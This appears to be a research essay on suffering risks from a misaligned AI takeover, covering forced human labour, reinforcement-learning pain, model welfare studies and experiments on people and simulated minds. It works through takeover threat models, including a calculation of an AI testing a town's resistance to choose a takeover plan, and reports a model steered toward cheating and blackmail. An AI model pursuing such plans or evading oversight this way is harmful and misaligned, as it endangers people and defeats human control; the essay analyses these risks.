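It is much less clear that human bodies would produce anything the AI wanted. The most plausible candidate is labour, since an AI that took over before it had enough robots would need people to run mines, power stations and chip factories. It might also want people for experiments. Humans take about 16 years to reach working age, around 140 times as long as a broiler chicken takes to reach slaughter weight, so the AI would have little reason to breed them, and the people at risk would mainly be those already alive.

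Mistreatment also reduces the value of human labour more than that of chicken meat. Producers can still sell the meat of a lame chicken, but a technician in constant pain makes mistakes and may sabotage the machinery. An AI that depended on skilled workers could have good reason to keep them healthy and fairly content. Chickens are a better precedent for work that people can do while underfed, exhausted and under guard, such as digging or hauling. Prisoners in twentieth-century labour camps did a great deal of such work, and their overseers could replace those who died.

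The AI would use people this way only until machines could do the work with fewer resources. Farmers did not keep most of the horses that tractors replaced, and the AI might likewise let people die or take the land they lived on.

### The capability-gap argument

In March 2026, the same precedent was used to argue that the most capable misaligned AI might cause the least suffering. People farm animals because getting meat, leather and eggs from them is cheaper than making these products from scratch. A civilisation with far better technology could have all these things without animals. Similarly, a strong AI could build whatever it needed instead of using the bodies it found, as a weak AI would have to.

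The argument concerns how much people would suffer during and after a successful AI takeover. An AI only slightly more capable than humanity would fight a long war with crude weapons, and then need people as workers or as a source of knowledge about human behaviour. If training had left it with a distorted preference for something like human company, it might satisfy that preference with actual humans.

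People breed dogs for companionship into shapes that cause chronic pain, because they can't yet make anything else that provides it. An AI that could overpower humanity but still needed human bodies could cause suffering in a similar way. A far more capable AI would take over in days and build machines to use instead of human bodies, so suffering would be greatest at middling capability.

If this is right, people have a reason to delay a takeover even if they could never prevent one. The AI's capability when it turns on people matters here, rather than how fast AI is improving. An AI that was improving very rapidly could still rebel early, while it was weak.

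A cheap enough substitute ends the use of living bodies, but better technology also makes bodies cheaper to use. An agent indifferent to suffering uses a body whenever doing so costs less than using a substitute. Suppose the cost of getting a product from a body falls from $4 to $2 a kilogram, while the cost of getting it from a substitute falls from $1,000 to $20. The substitute's cost has fallen by a much larger proportion, but the agent still uses bodies, and it may use more of them at $2 than it did at $4.

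Chicken farming has followed this pattern. Better breeding, feed and medicine have made chickens cheaper, and their number has risen more than tenfold since 1960. Humanity's growing capability has so far greatly increased the suffering of farmed animals, and no one has yet observed the decline in suffering that the argument predicts.

A superintelligence would probably bring about that decline in most kinds of human work. Even an idle person needs food and sleep, and nobody can redesign a person as freely as a machine. People might stay competitive longest at thinking, because a brain uses so little energy, but they think slowly and can't be copied.

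The total also depends on how long the AI stays at middling capability. If it needed all eight billion people for two years while it built robots, they would endure 16 billion person-years of forced labour. That is about twelve times the person-years of hunger in a two-month global famine, though far below the scale of an s-risk. An AI that stopped improving, or that couldn't get the materials for robots, might use people for generations.

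Greater capability could have the opposite effect on minds that an AI itself creates, because a more capable AI could run far more of them. The capability-gap argument therefore applies mainly to people alive at the time of the takeover and their descendants.

### Cultivated meat as a test

Cultivated meat, which producers grow from animal cells in steel tanks, is a direct test of whether substitutes end the use of animals. Singapore approved the first product for sale in 2020, and the United States followed in 2023. The technology works in the sense that people have eaten chicken grown from cells, but it has made no visible difference to the number of animals slaughtered.

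World meat production reached 374 million tonnes in 2024, up 7 million tonnes from 2023, according to FAO's *Agricultural production statistics 2010–2024* (2025). In North Carolina, Believer Meats built one of the largest cultivated-meat plants, with a planned capacity of at least 10,000 tonnes a year. Matching that one year's growth would take 700 plants producing 10,000 tonnes each. The company shut down in December 2025, soon after American regulators cleared it to sell its chicken.

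Cost is the main obstacle to growing meat from cells instead of raising animals. A chicken keeps itself warm, fights off infections and turns maize and soya into muscle with hardly any supervision. Cells in a tank have no immune system, so a producer has to keep everything sterile. The producer also has to supply purified nutrients and hormone-like proteins, and remove the waste. Some early producers relied on blood serum from the fetuses of slaughtered cows, so their product still depended on slaughter.

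Politics has slowed cultivated meat too. By the end of 2025, at least seven American states, including Florida and Texas, had banned its sale, and many shoppers say they wouldn't eat it. An AI replacing human labour would face no farm lobby and have no attachment to the traditional product, so once its substitutes were cheaper, they might spread faster than cultivated meat has.

The evidence so far supports only the claim that substitutes replace animals when they cost less. Tractors replaced horses because they did the work for less, but cultivated meat still costs more than conventional meat and has replaced almost none of it. An AI that could build a substitute for human labour might likewise keep using humans while they cost less.

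### Warning shots, cruel goals and sentient substitutes

The most important practical objection is that a weak AI might lose. A failed takeover could be a warning shot, a limited disaster that alarms people enough to prevent a larger one. The capability-gap argument omits this possibility because it covers only successful takeovers.

Suppose that a strong AI would certainly win and cause 100 units of suffering, while a weak one would win half the time and cause 150 units when it did. If people who defeated the weak AI then prevented any further attempt, the expected suffering would be 75 units, ignoring the harm done by the failed attempt. If they learned nothing and a strong AI took over later, it would be 125. Whether an early failure is better than a late one therefore depends on how people respond to it, and the capability-gap argument includes no estimate of that response.

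The argument also does not apply to an AI that wants people to suffer. A weak AI with this goal would become more capable after winning and use that capability to cause more suffering, which would soon exceed the suffering during the takeover.

A further objection is that the things an AI builds to replace people might be able to suffer, and an indifferent AI would have no reason to prevent it. Producing meat doesn't require a mind, because muscle can grow without a brain and people who eat chicken don't need the bird to have had experiences. Hauling and digging probably don't require one either. But if an AI wanted something that could learn new tasks, predict what a person would do or keep it company as a person might, the design that takes the fewest resources might have a mind.

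## Pain as a learning signal

A superintelligence that built a mind to do a job would need that mind to learn the job and avoid damaging itself. Pain helps animals learn and avoid injury. If no other signal worked as well for the same resources, a superintelligence indifferent to suffering could build pain into every such mind it made.

A superintelligence might not need conscious workers. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024) reports that some researchers expect conscious machines to be better at solving problems and dealing with people, but it describes these benefits as speculative and poorly defined. Any design that learns well enough could still be conscious, whether or not consciousness improves its performance. If so, the question is whether such a design must also feel bad to learn well.

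### What pain does for animals

A child who touches a hot pan pulls her hand away by a spinal reflex that starts before she feels anything. The pain that follows makes her protect the hand for days while it heals and remember to leave the pan alone next time.

Some people are born without the protection that pain provides. In one form of congenital insensitivity to pain, a mutation disables Nav1.7, a sodium channel that damage-sensing nerve cells need to send signals. *Post-operative analgesic regime in a patient with congenital indifference to pain* describes the condition as extremely rare. It usually becomes apparent in early childhood, through broken bones, infected wounds and accidental self-inflicted injuries. According to *A novel SCN9A splicing mutation in a compound heterozygous girl*, the accumulated damage contributes to affected children's shorter lives.

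*Congenital Insensitivity to Pain: Novel SCN9A Missense and In-Frame Deletion Mutations* describes a British girl who cannot feel pain. At six months she bit her fingers while teething and showed no distress at the injuries. She later scraped her feet raw while learning to walk. When she broke a bone in her foot at four, doctors mistook the redness for a skin infection and didn't X-ray the foot for weeks. Her cognitive development was normal, and by five, adults had taught her to stop biting her fingers by reasoning with her. Al-Hroub, Al-Salahat and colleagues (2024), in *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain*, write that people with the condition can live longer with careful medical attention.

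Reasoning and other people's vigilance can do part of what pain does, but they are slower, and a baby can't reason. A machine could instead be built with damage sensors and a program that puts repairs ahead of other tasks.

The girl could still feel bad in other ways, and the sight of blood upset her. Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish teacher who raised a family, is a better example of someone who manages with little distress of any kind. Doctors and geneticists published her case in 2019. She needed almost no pain relief after a hand operation that most patients find very painful, and scored the lowest possible on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. She carries a rare genetic change that raises her level of anandamide, which the body makes and which acts on the same receptors as cannabis.

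Cameron also burned and cut herself without noticing, and one of her hips had degenerated badly before anyone knew there was a problem. She reported frequent memory lapses too. Her case shows that an intelligent adult can function with very little suffering in a society where nearly everyone else feels pain, although she was injured as a result.

Punishment can speed up learning, which might give an AI another reason to use it. *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness*, an essay on researcher Brian Tomasik's website Reducing Suffering, collects some of the evidence. In early experiments, rats choosing between two options learned faster from punishment alone than from reward alone. People sorting items into two categories also learned more from hearing they were wrong than from hearing they were right.

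The likely explanation is that, with only two categories, a learner told "wrong" also learns which answer was right, while one told "right" may just have made a lucky guess. This has little to do with pain. In an experiment with four categories, the two kinds of feedback worked equally well. An AI could send its workers the same information without making it unpleasant, if the unpleasantness is separate from the information.

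### Rewards have no natural zero

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes an action, receives a number called a reward and moves to a new state. Over many rounds, it adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible in the long run. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount *g* of 0.9, the next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by 0.9, and the one after that by 0.81. The value *V* of a state is the discounted total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards. If the agent receives the same reward *r* at every step forever, the value of its state is *r*/(1 − *g*), or 10*r* when *g* is 0.9.

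Suppose a robot receives a reward of −10 at every step while its leg is broken and −1 at every step while the leg is intact, and the leg stays in either condition unless something changes it. The robot's designers then add 11 to every reward.

| State | Original reward | Original value | Reward after adding 11 | Value after adding 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken leg | −10 | −100 | 1 | 10 |
| Sound leg | −1 | −10 | 10 | 100 |

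The reward for an intact leg is 90 higher than the reward for a broken one in both cases, so the robot would protect its leg just as hard. If negative rewards were pain and positive rewards were pleasure, the designers would have turned a life of only pain into one of only pleasure without changing the robot's behavior.

In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, Tomasik (2014) gives a similar proof for an agent that lives for a fixed number of steps, but he finds the conclusion absurd. A computer stores negative numbers as strings of ones and zeros, just as it stores other numbers, and it is hard to see why only some strings should hurt. He quotes the computer scientist Lenhart Schubert, who points out that the robot would still yell for help when injured, so its pain would seem to remain.

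The proof fails when the agent can affect how long it receives rewards. Suppose a robot in a maze receives −1 per step until it gets out, with no discounting. A 5-step route scores −5 and a 20-step route scores −20, so the robot takes the shorter one. If its designers add 2 to every reward, the same routes score 5 and 20, and the robot does best by never leaving. The designers can fix this by treating the exit as a state that also gives a reward of 2 at every step forever, with a discount to keep the totals finite.

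Tomasik considers using this exception to locate the boundary between pain and pleasure. An agent that could end its own life would do so early if its rewards were negative and put it off if they were positive, so zero might mark the point where experience becomes worse than nothing. He doubts that it does, because he would still feel the difference between pain and pleasure even if he knew exactly when he would die.

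### Prediction errors

Many reinforcement learners learn by comparing what they get with what they expected. The prediction error is *r* + *gV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*), where *s* is the agent's previous state and *s*′ is its new one. A positive error means that things turned out better than the agent expected, so it raises *V*(*s*), its estimate of the previous state's value.

Adding a constant *c* to every reward adds *c*/(1 − *g*) to every value. The new prediction error is therefore

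(*r* + *c*) + *g*[*V*(*s*′) + *c*/(1 − *g*)] − [*V*(*s*) + *c*/(1 − *g*)].

The terms that contain *c* are *c* + *gc*/(1 − *g*) − *c*/(1 − *g*). The last two add up to −*c*, which cancels the first, so the error doesn't change. If the robot breaks its leg during a step whose reward is still −1, the original error is −1 + 0.9 × (−100) − (−10) = −81. After the designers add 11 to every reward, the error is 10 + 0.9 × 10 − 100 = −81.

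Under this account, relabelling the rewards would make no lasting difference to how the robot felt. The robot would feel better temporarily only if the designers changed the rewards after training, because every reward would then be 11 higher than expected. For a robot that stayed in one state and corrected its estimate by a tenth of the error at each step, the improvement would shrink by 1% per step and halve in about 69 steps.

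In *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Daswani and Leike (2015) propose that an agent's happiness is its prediction error. They distinguish happiness from pleasure, which they treat as reward, and set aside whether the agent is conscious of either. In their example, a woman on a plane accepts a free drink just as the intercom announces that the engines have failed. The drink is a reward, but she is unhappy because she now expects a much worse future than she did before the announcement.

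They prove that an agent that already knows its environment has an average happiness of zero, because its good and bad surprises cancel. If suffering tracked prediction error, an AI's fully trained workers would be neither happy nor unhappy on balance. There could still be a huge amount of suffering, because each bad surprise would still be bad for the worker who had it. Some workers could also average below zero, because an agent that judges each state by the best possible behaviour, but often has to act differently in order to explore, has an average error of zero or less.

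The size of the error also has no fixed meaning. Multiplying every reward by 100 multiplies every error by 100 but doesn't change the agent's best choices. Daswani and Leike accept that this change preserves only the sign of happiness. Their definition therefore can't distinguish agony in one machine from mild disappointment in another, which is a serious gap for anyone estimating the risk of severe suffering.

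They tested the definition on data from a smartphone game in which 18,420 people chose between sure rewards and gambles and occasionally rated their happiness. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with people's ratings, while a simpler model that added up recent rewards reached 0.59. They call the result inconclusive because rewards in the game averaged close to zero, so the two models made similar predictions.

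Prediction error fits relief and disappointment better than it fits physical pain. A month-old toothache is no longer surprising, but it still hurts. Tomasik makes a similar point about pleasure. Dopamine, the brain chemical that researchers most often link to prediction error, spikes in a trained animal when it gets a signal that a reward is coming, not when it consumes the reward. People mostly enjoy a drink while drinking it, so Tomasik thinks pleasure comes from the reward itself.

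But the objection doesn't show that negative rewards are painful, since the choice of zero is still arbitrary. If pain is bad because of something other than prediction error, such as how a mind responds to damage, adding a constant to the rewards wouldn't remove that either.

### Why animals have both pain and pleasure

Schubert tried to design a robot that learned only from pleasure. If it enjoyed looking after an injured leg, it would injure itself, and if it enjoyed narrowly escaping injury, it would look for danger. He thought the problem might be solvable, but not easily. Pain seems well suited to things an animal should avoid altogether, and Tomasik considers avoidance a plausible basis for the difference between good and bad experiences. But he notes that one can describe a robot balancing a pole either as seeking a balanced pole or as avoiding a fallen one.

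The economist Yew-Kwang Ng suggested in 1995 that animals feel both pleasure and pain because strong feelings use energy. In his view, an animal that is neutral most of the time, with occasional pleasure and pain, uses less energy than one that is always ecstatic to some degree.

This means that a worker designed to save energy could feel pain but never pleasure. Suppose a worker makes 100 parts a day on nine days out of ten and none on the tenth, when its machine breaks, and each unit of pleasure or pain uses one unit of energy. If its feelings are neutral at 100 parts, it feels nothing on the good days and 100 units of pain on the bad one, using an average of 10 units of energy a day. If they are neutral at zero parts, it feels 100 units of pleasure on each good day and nothing on the bad one, using an average of 90 units a day.

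In general, the design that uses the least energy puts the neutral point at the median outcome. A life of steady work then contains more pain than pleasure if its rare events are disasters, and more pleasure than pain if they are windfalls. If energy use rises with the square of the feeling's intensity, the best neutral point is the mean outcome, and pleasure and pain cancel exactly.

Tomasik suggests that animals have separate systems for reward and punishment because neurons can't fire at a negative rate, and keeping both systems quiet most of the time saves energy. An AI's digital workers might not have this reason to feel pain. A typical program stores each reward in 64 bits whatever its value, so changing which value counts as neutral saves no energy. If pain and pleasure exist in their familiar forms because of how neurons work, a designer using other materials could leave both out.

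### Suffering subroutines

Pain is so widespread among animals that Sotala and Gloor think it may be the simplest way to guide behaviour. The inference is weak, because natural selection could only modify the nervous systems that animals already had, whereas a superintelligence could start from scratch. But if it obtained workers by training many candidates and keeping the best performers, as developers train AI systems today, the workers might have something like pain that the superintelligence neither designed nor knew about.

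Sotala and Gloor also give a reason why such workers might suffer without much happiness to balance it. They draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative emotions push people towards specific responses, such as running away, while positive ones encourage play and exploration that build skills and friendships. An AI that wanted obedient workers could use the specific responses, but might have little use for workers who accumulated friends and resources of their own.

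Research needs exploration, which play might help with, so an AI might build its scientists with more positive emotions than its miners. But Fredrickson's theory is about human emotions, which may be a poor guide to minds that never had to find a mate or raise children.

An AI's workers could suffer even if the AI cared about the welfare of some beings. If its makers had taught it to care only about humans, it might ignore suffering in anything else. Even an AI that wanted to maximise happiness minus suffering might let its workers suffer if that allowed it to expand faster. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that every second of delay in colonising space forgoes 10^14 potential lives. An AI that took this estimate literally would not delay expansion for long to redesign its robots so that they didn't suffer.

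The way an AI controlled its workers could also hurt them. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that people who try to align AI systems that have moral standing could easily mistreat them by confining them, deceiving them or altering their goals. They are writing about human developers, but a superintelligence would have the same need for reliable workers and might lack whatever reluctance those developers have to mistreat them.

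Tomasik applies the idea of suffering to things much smaller than workers. Reducing Suffering's *What are suffering subroutines* defines them as parts of a larger system that one might regard as suffering to some degree. A subroutine is a piece of a program that performs one task, such as sorting a list. Tomasik thinks that sentience comes in degrees and that even simple programs might have a trace of it. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013) suggests that present-day automated stock trading systems might be at least somewhat conscious.

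If Tomasik is right, almost any large amount of computing carries some risk of causing suffering, and the future might contain suffering even if every complete mind in it were happy. But it would be very hard to tell which subroutines were suffering. Tomasik considers a program that finds the shortest route through a network. It might be happy because it nearly always succeeds, or miserable because it spends most of its running time not having succeeded yet. He compares the question to asking whether a boulder on a beach is more like a table or a chair.

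Tomasik suggests multiplying how bad a state would be by how well the description of that state fits the system. Suppose frustrating a person's goals counts as −100, and the same description fits a simple subroutine one billionth as well. Each frustrated subroutine then counts as −10^-7, which is negligible, but a civilisation that ran 10^25 of them would reach a total of −10^18, equivalent to 10^16 frustrated people. If the description does not fit subroutines at all, the total is zero. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and Tomasik says he feels little concern for present-day software.

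### Motivation by degrees of pleasure

The philosopher David Pearce imagines a future in which people are motivated by what he calls gradients of well-being instead of by pain and pleasure. A person would feel wonderful most of the time and slightly less wonderful when they touched a hot pan, and the drop would be large enough to make them let go.

Adding a constant to a machine's rewards would not achieve this, for the reasons given above. Pearce's proposal requires a mind that works differently from one in pain but still responds to injury well enough to survive. Cameron's case suggests that human minds can partly do this. Tomasik adds that people can usually hold down jobs whether they are cheerful or gloomy by temperament. Similarly, a teacher can get students through an exam by making lessons fun or by threatening to fail them.

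He doubts that a functioning civilisation could eliminate pain entirely. Some systems would have to respond urgently to bad news, and if their responses were close enough to those of an animal in pain, he would call those responses pain too. But he thinks greatly reducing suffering is possible in principle.

Pearce's proposal shows at most that an AI could have willing and capable workers who did not suffer. An indifferent AI would attempt this only if happy workers used fewer resources than suffering ones.

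### Whether pain and pleasure cost the same

In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman (2012) considers computers designed to produce as much pleasure or as much pain as possible from each unit of energy. He expects the two to be equally efficient because both need consciousness, memory and a connection to decision-making, and there is no obvious reason why one would need more of these than the other.

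In humans, the worst pains seem more intense than the best pleasures. Shulman attributes this to evolution. A fatal injury deprives an animal of all its future offspring, while any one mating adds only a few, so natural selection favored extreme pain more strongly than extreme pleasure. Designers of artificial minds wouldn't have to copy this imbalance.

A commenter, Gwern, objected that a body can go wrong in far more ways than it can go right, so states that warrant pain are easier to produce. Shulman answered that the link between pain and a damaged body is a product of evolution. Gwern replied that this answer works only for minds cut off from the world. If a mind has accurate information about its surroundings and goals that concern them, satisfying it takes energy, because someone has to arrange those surroundings to suit it.

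Knutsson (2017) doubts that the question has a clear meaning, because nobody has defined comparable units of pleasure and pain. Without such units, he points out, there is no way to tell whether a joule of energy could produce more fear or more pride. He adds that machines for producing pain might be easier to build than machines for producing pleasure, even if both were equally efficient. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* raises a related doubt. On some views, pleasure is only the absence of pain and unmet needs, so perfect contentment is the upper limit and the worst agony has no positive counterpart.

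Even if Shulman is right, his argument applies little to workers. He explicitly sets aside the problem of controlling behaviour, because his machines would only feel. A worker's feelings have to change with how its work is going, so the reasons pain evolved in animals could apply again, including the need to avoid rare but serious accidents. If pleasure and suffering were equally energy-efficient, an AI would have one less reason to prefer suffering workers, but that would not show that the most productive workers were happy.

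### Experiments on language models

Researchers have begun to look for states resembling pain and pleasure in language models. In 2024 Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues asked several models to play a simple game for points. They told the models that the highest-scoring option carried a penalty of pain, and varied the pain's stated intensity. Some models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose the highest-scoring option when the stated pain was mild and gave up points when it was severe. The pain existed only as words in the prompt, so the experiment shows that a model can weigh the idea of pain against other aims. Any model trained on human writing would have learned that people avoid severe pain.

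In May 2025, Anthropic published a welfare assessment of its model Claude Opus 4. Given a choice of tasks, the model tended to avoid harmful ones. It showed what Anthropic called apparent distress when users persistently asked for harmful content, and in simulated conversations it often ended such exchanges when it could. Anthropic later let the model end some real conversations. These preferences were fairly consistent, but Anthropic had trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and a model could learn to refuse without feeling anything.

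In 2026 Anthropic's researchers found patterns of activity inside a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, that corresponded to emotions such as fear and desperation. When they strengthened the pattern for desperation, the model became more likely to cheat on programming tasks and to use blackmail in a test scenario. This is stronger evidence than a model's choices or statements, because it shows that an internal state affects behaviour in roughly the way the emotion would in a person. But it does not show that the model feels desperate. A novelist can also use an understanding of despair to decide what a character does next without feeling it.

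A model's statements about its feelings are weak evidence for or against its having them, because it was trained on many human descriptions of pain and its developers may have rewarded it for talking about itself in a certain way. Even people's reports can miss real suffering. Tomasik cites a survey of German doctors who used the sedative midazolam for endoscopies. Most of the doctors had seen patients struggle fiercely or had needed to hold them down, but most patients remembered nothing afterwards because the drug stops memories from forming.

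The rewards that developers use in training can't settle the matter either. One widely used method scores a group of answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change how far each answer is above or below the average, so shifting all the scores from negative to positive produces the same model.

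## Experiments on living humans and on simulated minds

An AI that had no use for human workers might still want humans as experimental subjects. Before and during a takeover, it would want to predict how people would resist or comply, such as how long a city would hold out without electricity or which false orders soldiers would obey. It might also study human bodies to design a weapon against them. Long after the takeover, it might study people because they are the only known species to have evolved and then built computers. An AI spreading through space could eventually meet another species' machines, and studying people might help it predict how those machines would bargain and fight.

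The AI would lose interest in predicting human resistance once people could no longer resist, but it could remain interested in what evolution produces on other planets for as long as it expected to meet aliens.

### When an experiment is worth running

Statisticians call the gain from an experiment its value of information. Let *U* be how well the AI's final goal turns out, *a* the plan it chooses and *y* the result of the experiment. The value of information is then

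E[max_*a* E(*U* | *a*, *y*)] − max_*a* E(*U* | *a*),

which is the expected score if the AI chooses its plan after seeing the result, minus the expected score if it chooses without it. The experiment is worth running only if this difference is greater than its cost.

Suppose an AI could seize power by a fast plan or a slow one. The fast plan takes a week and scores 100 if people give up and 0 if they fight. The slow plan takes ten years and scores 70 either way. The AI thinks there is a 60% chance that people would give up, so the fast plan has an expected score of 60 and the AI chooses the slow one. But it could first attack a remote town, whose response has an 80% chance of matching the rest of the world's. If the town gives up, which has a 56% chance of happening, the AI would be 86% sure that the world would too, and would choose the fast plan. If the town fights, it would keep to the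 slow plan. Running this experiment first raises the AI's expected score from 70 to 78.8, so it is worth up to 8.8 points, in a calculation that does not include the townspeople's suffering.

Now suppose the AI starts out 95% sure that people would give up. Even if the town fought, the AI would still put the chance at 83% and choose the fast plan. Since no result could change its decision, the experiment is worth nothing.

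By the same reasoning, an AI would use only a limited number of subjects. Suppose that after studying *n* people it still expects to lose *K*/*n* through ignorance, and that studying each person uses resources worth *c*. It does best to stop at *n* = √(*K*/*c*). If *K* is a million and *c* is 1, it stops at 1,000 people. The tenth subject reduces the expected loss by about 11,000 and the thousandth by about 1.

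The AI therefore experiments less as it learns more, but not necessarily soon. If each subject took a hundredth of the resources, or the stakes were a hundred times higher, the AI would use 10,000 subjects instead of 1,000. A superintelligence with galaxies at stake and experiments that took very few resources could run an enormous number before stopping, and one with an easily satisfied goal might keep experimenting because it had no better use for its resources.

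### Records, tissue, simulations and people

Much of the information an AI would seek is already on record. Historians have described how people behave in sieges, famines and occupations, and hospitals hold the medical histories of millions of patients. An AI that talks to people every day can also test, without hurting anyone, which arguments persuade them. But it can't rely on records alone to answer questions about a situation that has never arisen, such as a war with a superintelligence.

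To study biology, an AI could experiment on living tissue. Organoids are small clumps of cells that grow to resemble part of an organ, and organs-on-chips keep living cells in tiny channels that imitate conditions in the body. They can show whether a chemical damages the liver, but they can't predict what a person will decide. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to annual statistics on scientific procedures on living animals 2025*, Sarah Bailey of the University of Bath says that whole animals remain essential for studying development, ageing, the brain and the immune system. A superintelligence could presumably do more with tissue than we can, but a clump of brain cells good enough to replace a brain might be able to feel.

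An AI can simulate the same afternoon a million times and change one detail each time. However, the simulation contains only what the AI has put into it, so a mistaken assumption about people could spoil every run. Living people respond to things the AI has not thought of, but experiments on them are slow, and nobody can return them to the state they were in before the experiment.

An AI would therefore have good reason to study some living people to check its simulations, but little reason to study billions. If it held 100,000 people for ten years, they would endure a million person-years of captivity. That would be far worse than any medical atrocity on record. A two-month global famine, however, would cause 1.3 billion person-years of hunger, more than a thousand times as many.

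### How often animal experiments are severe

Animal research gives some idea of how often experiments cause severe suffering when researchers don't want to cause any. The table uses the latest figures from the Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026) and the European Commission's *Summary report on statistical information on the use of animals in procedures* (2026). It leaves out the breeding of genetically altered animals.

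| Severity | Great Britain, 2025 | EU and Norway, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 1.3% | 8.7% |
| Moderate | 28.9% | 36.3% |
| Mild | 49% | 51.9% |
| Less than the harm of inserting a needle | 17.2% | Counted as mild |
| Under anaesthesia until death | 4% | 3.1% |
| Total procedures | 1.32 million | 8.08 million |

A severe procedure causes a major departure from the animal's usual health and well-being, such as a long illness in which it needs help to eat and drink. A moderate procedure causes a significant disturbance that does not threaten the animal's life. British researchers also classify a procedure as severe if they find the animal dead, unless they can establish that it did not suffer severely, so the severe category includes some animals that may have died without much pain.

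The British share fell from 3.4% in a single year, probably because testers adopted a substitute. Chris Magee of Understanding Animal Research, an organisation that defends animal experiments, told the Science Media Centre that severe outcomes in tests for regulators fell from more than 35,000 to 3,500. That drop accounts for nearly all of the national fall of about 32,000. Magee credits new ways of testing batches of potentially lethal substances. The number of mice needed to test the strength of each batch fell from 52,213 to 412.

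Laboratories don't always adopt a substitute when one exists. A researcher can make certain antibodies by injecting tumour cells into a mouse's abdomen and draining the fluid that builds up there. Cells in a culture vessel can make the antibodies instead. The Home Office recorded no use of the mouse method in 2025, but the European Commission counted almost 36,000 uses in 2023, nearly all of them in France, and classed 95% as severe.

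Laws on pain relief also keep these figures down. European law requires researchers to use anaesthesia or other pain relief unless it would be inappropriate, and Britain has similar rules. Most surgery with general anaesthesia and good pain relief afterwards counts as moderate, but the same operation on a conscious animal would be severe. No law would make an AI use these drugs. If every moderate procedure and every procedure under terminal anaesthesia became severe without them, the severe share would be 34% in Britain and 48% in the EU. These estimates are too high, because many moderate procedures involve no surgery.

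Tests for regulators make up 19% of British experiments, and an AI would also have no regulators to satisfy, so the statistics are a poor guide to which experiments it would run. They also leave out harm from housing and transport, and captivity might be worse for a human prisoner than the experiments.

### When the result depends on pain

In the forced swim test, a researcher puts a mouse in deep water with no way out and times how long it struggles before it floats. Scientists have used the test to study depression. The test depends on the mouse's distress, since the researcher would learn nothing from a mouse that did not mind the water. British researchers reported 93 forced swims in 2025.

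Experiments that require harm often don't require pain. In one kind of poison test, researchers look for the dose that kills half of the animals. In the EU, 61% of rodent uses in such tests were severe. The result depends on how many animals die, not on how much pain they feel. But researchers may withhold painkillers because the drugs might change how the poison acts and distort the result.

An AI that wanted to know whether hungry or frightened people would surrender might need its subjects to be hungry or afraid. For most questions about the body, it could anaesthetise its subjects and still get its answer. It would sometimes have a reason to, because pain raises the heart rate and releases hormones that can distort a measurement, and a struggling subject can break the equipment. A paralysing drug would also stop the struggling, but it wouldn't relieve pain. British researchers are allowed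 to use such drugs only with appropriate anaesthesia or pain relief, whereas an AI might use them alone.

### Indifference in the Tuskegee study

The United States Public Health Service ran a study of untreated syphilis in and around Tuskegee, Alabama, from 1932 to 1972. Its doctors recruited about 600 poor Black men, 399 of whom had the disease, and told them they were being treated for "bad blood". The doctors wanted to follow the disease until the men died and then examine the bodies. In 1933 one of them, Oliver Wenger, wrote to a colleague that they had "no further interest in these patients until they die".

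Untreated syphilis can damage the heart, brain and eyes. The doctors wanted to record this damage. The men's pain contributed nothing to the study, and the doctors relieved or caused it depending on what the study needed. They gave the men aspirin and an iron tonic, which encouraged them to keep coming without affecting the disease. They also put needles into the men's spines to find out whether the infection had reached the nervous system, and described this as a special free treatment.

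Penicillin became the standard treatment for syphilis during the 1940s, but the doctors running the Tuskegee study kept the men in it from getting the drug. The study ended only after a whistleblower took the story to the press.

By then the study could teach researchers almost nothing new. A Norwegian doctor had published a follow-up of hundreds of untreated patients in 1929, before the study began, and penicillin had made the course of untreated syphilis much less important to medicine. Officials can continue a project out of habit or to protect their reputations. A goal-directed AI would have stopped decades earlier, but only because it had nothing more to learn from the men.

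### Mind crime

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "mind crime" for harm that an AI does to minds inside its own computers. For example, he thought an AI might create conscious simulations of humans, possibly trillions of them, to study psychology, and delete them once they were no longer informative.

To predict what a particular woman will do when soldiers come to her door, an AI needs a model that responds as she would. The more accurate the model, the more it may need parts that function like her memories, fear and love for her children. If those parts are detailed enough, the model might actually feel afraid.

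If simulated minds can suffer, an AI that experiments on them could cause suffering without affecting anyone outside the computer. It could do this before a takeover, and people who monitored only its actions in the world would not notice.

The energy requirements are small. If a simulated brain used 20 watts, like a biological one, a trillion one-hour simulations would use as much energy as a large power station produces in a little over two years. Together they would contain 114 million person-years of experience.

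Sotala and Gloor think that simulated minds could one day outnumber all others, in which case mind crime could lead to any of their three grades of suffering outcome. An indifferent AI could cause this, but so could an AI that cared only about humans, since it might still run simulations full of suffering animals. An AI might also create suffering minds to put pressure on another agent. In their remaining example, which involves no research, the AI's makers tell it to give every living person a planet or galaxy to rule without restrictions, and some of the new rulers are cruel.

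### Simulating the history of life

Sotala and Gloor suggest that an AI might also simulate evolution to locate the Great Filter. This is the economist Robin Hanson's name for whatever stops most lifeless planets from producing a civilisation that spreads through space. The AI can expect few rivals if the obstacle is the origin of life, but it may be in danger itself if civilisations usually destroy themselves just before they spread.

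DiGiovanni adds that a civilisation might simulate how different kinds of life evolve to avoid harmful encounters with others. Many generations of simulated animals could suffer from hunger, disease and predators. The civilisation might leave the suffering in because removing it would make the simulation less accurate or would take time and effort.

By a rough calculation, an AI that controls a star could run even a very detailed version. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time, and if each has 100,000 neurons, together they have as many neurons as 12 trillion human brains. Running all of them for 400 million years, with the same energy per neuron as a human brain, would take about 3 × 10^30 joules, which the Sun gives off in two hours. Including larger animals and the physical environment would raise this estimate.

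If only one simulated history in a million produced a technological species, the AI would need to run about a million of them to see it happen once, which would use the Sun's entire energy output for about 240 years. If simulated animals can suffer, those runs would contain about a million times the suffering in Earth's past, which would qualify as an s-risk.

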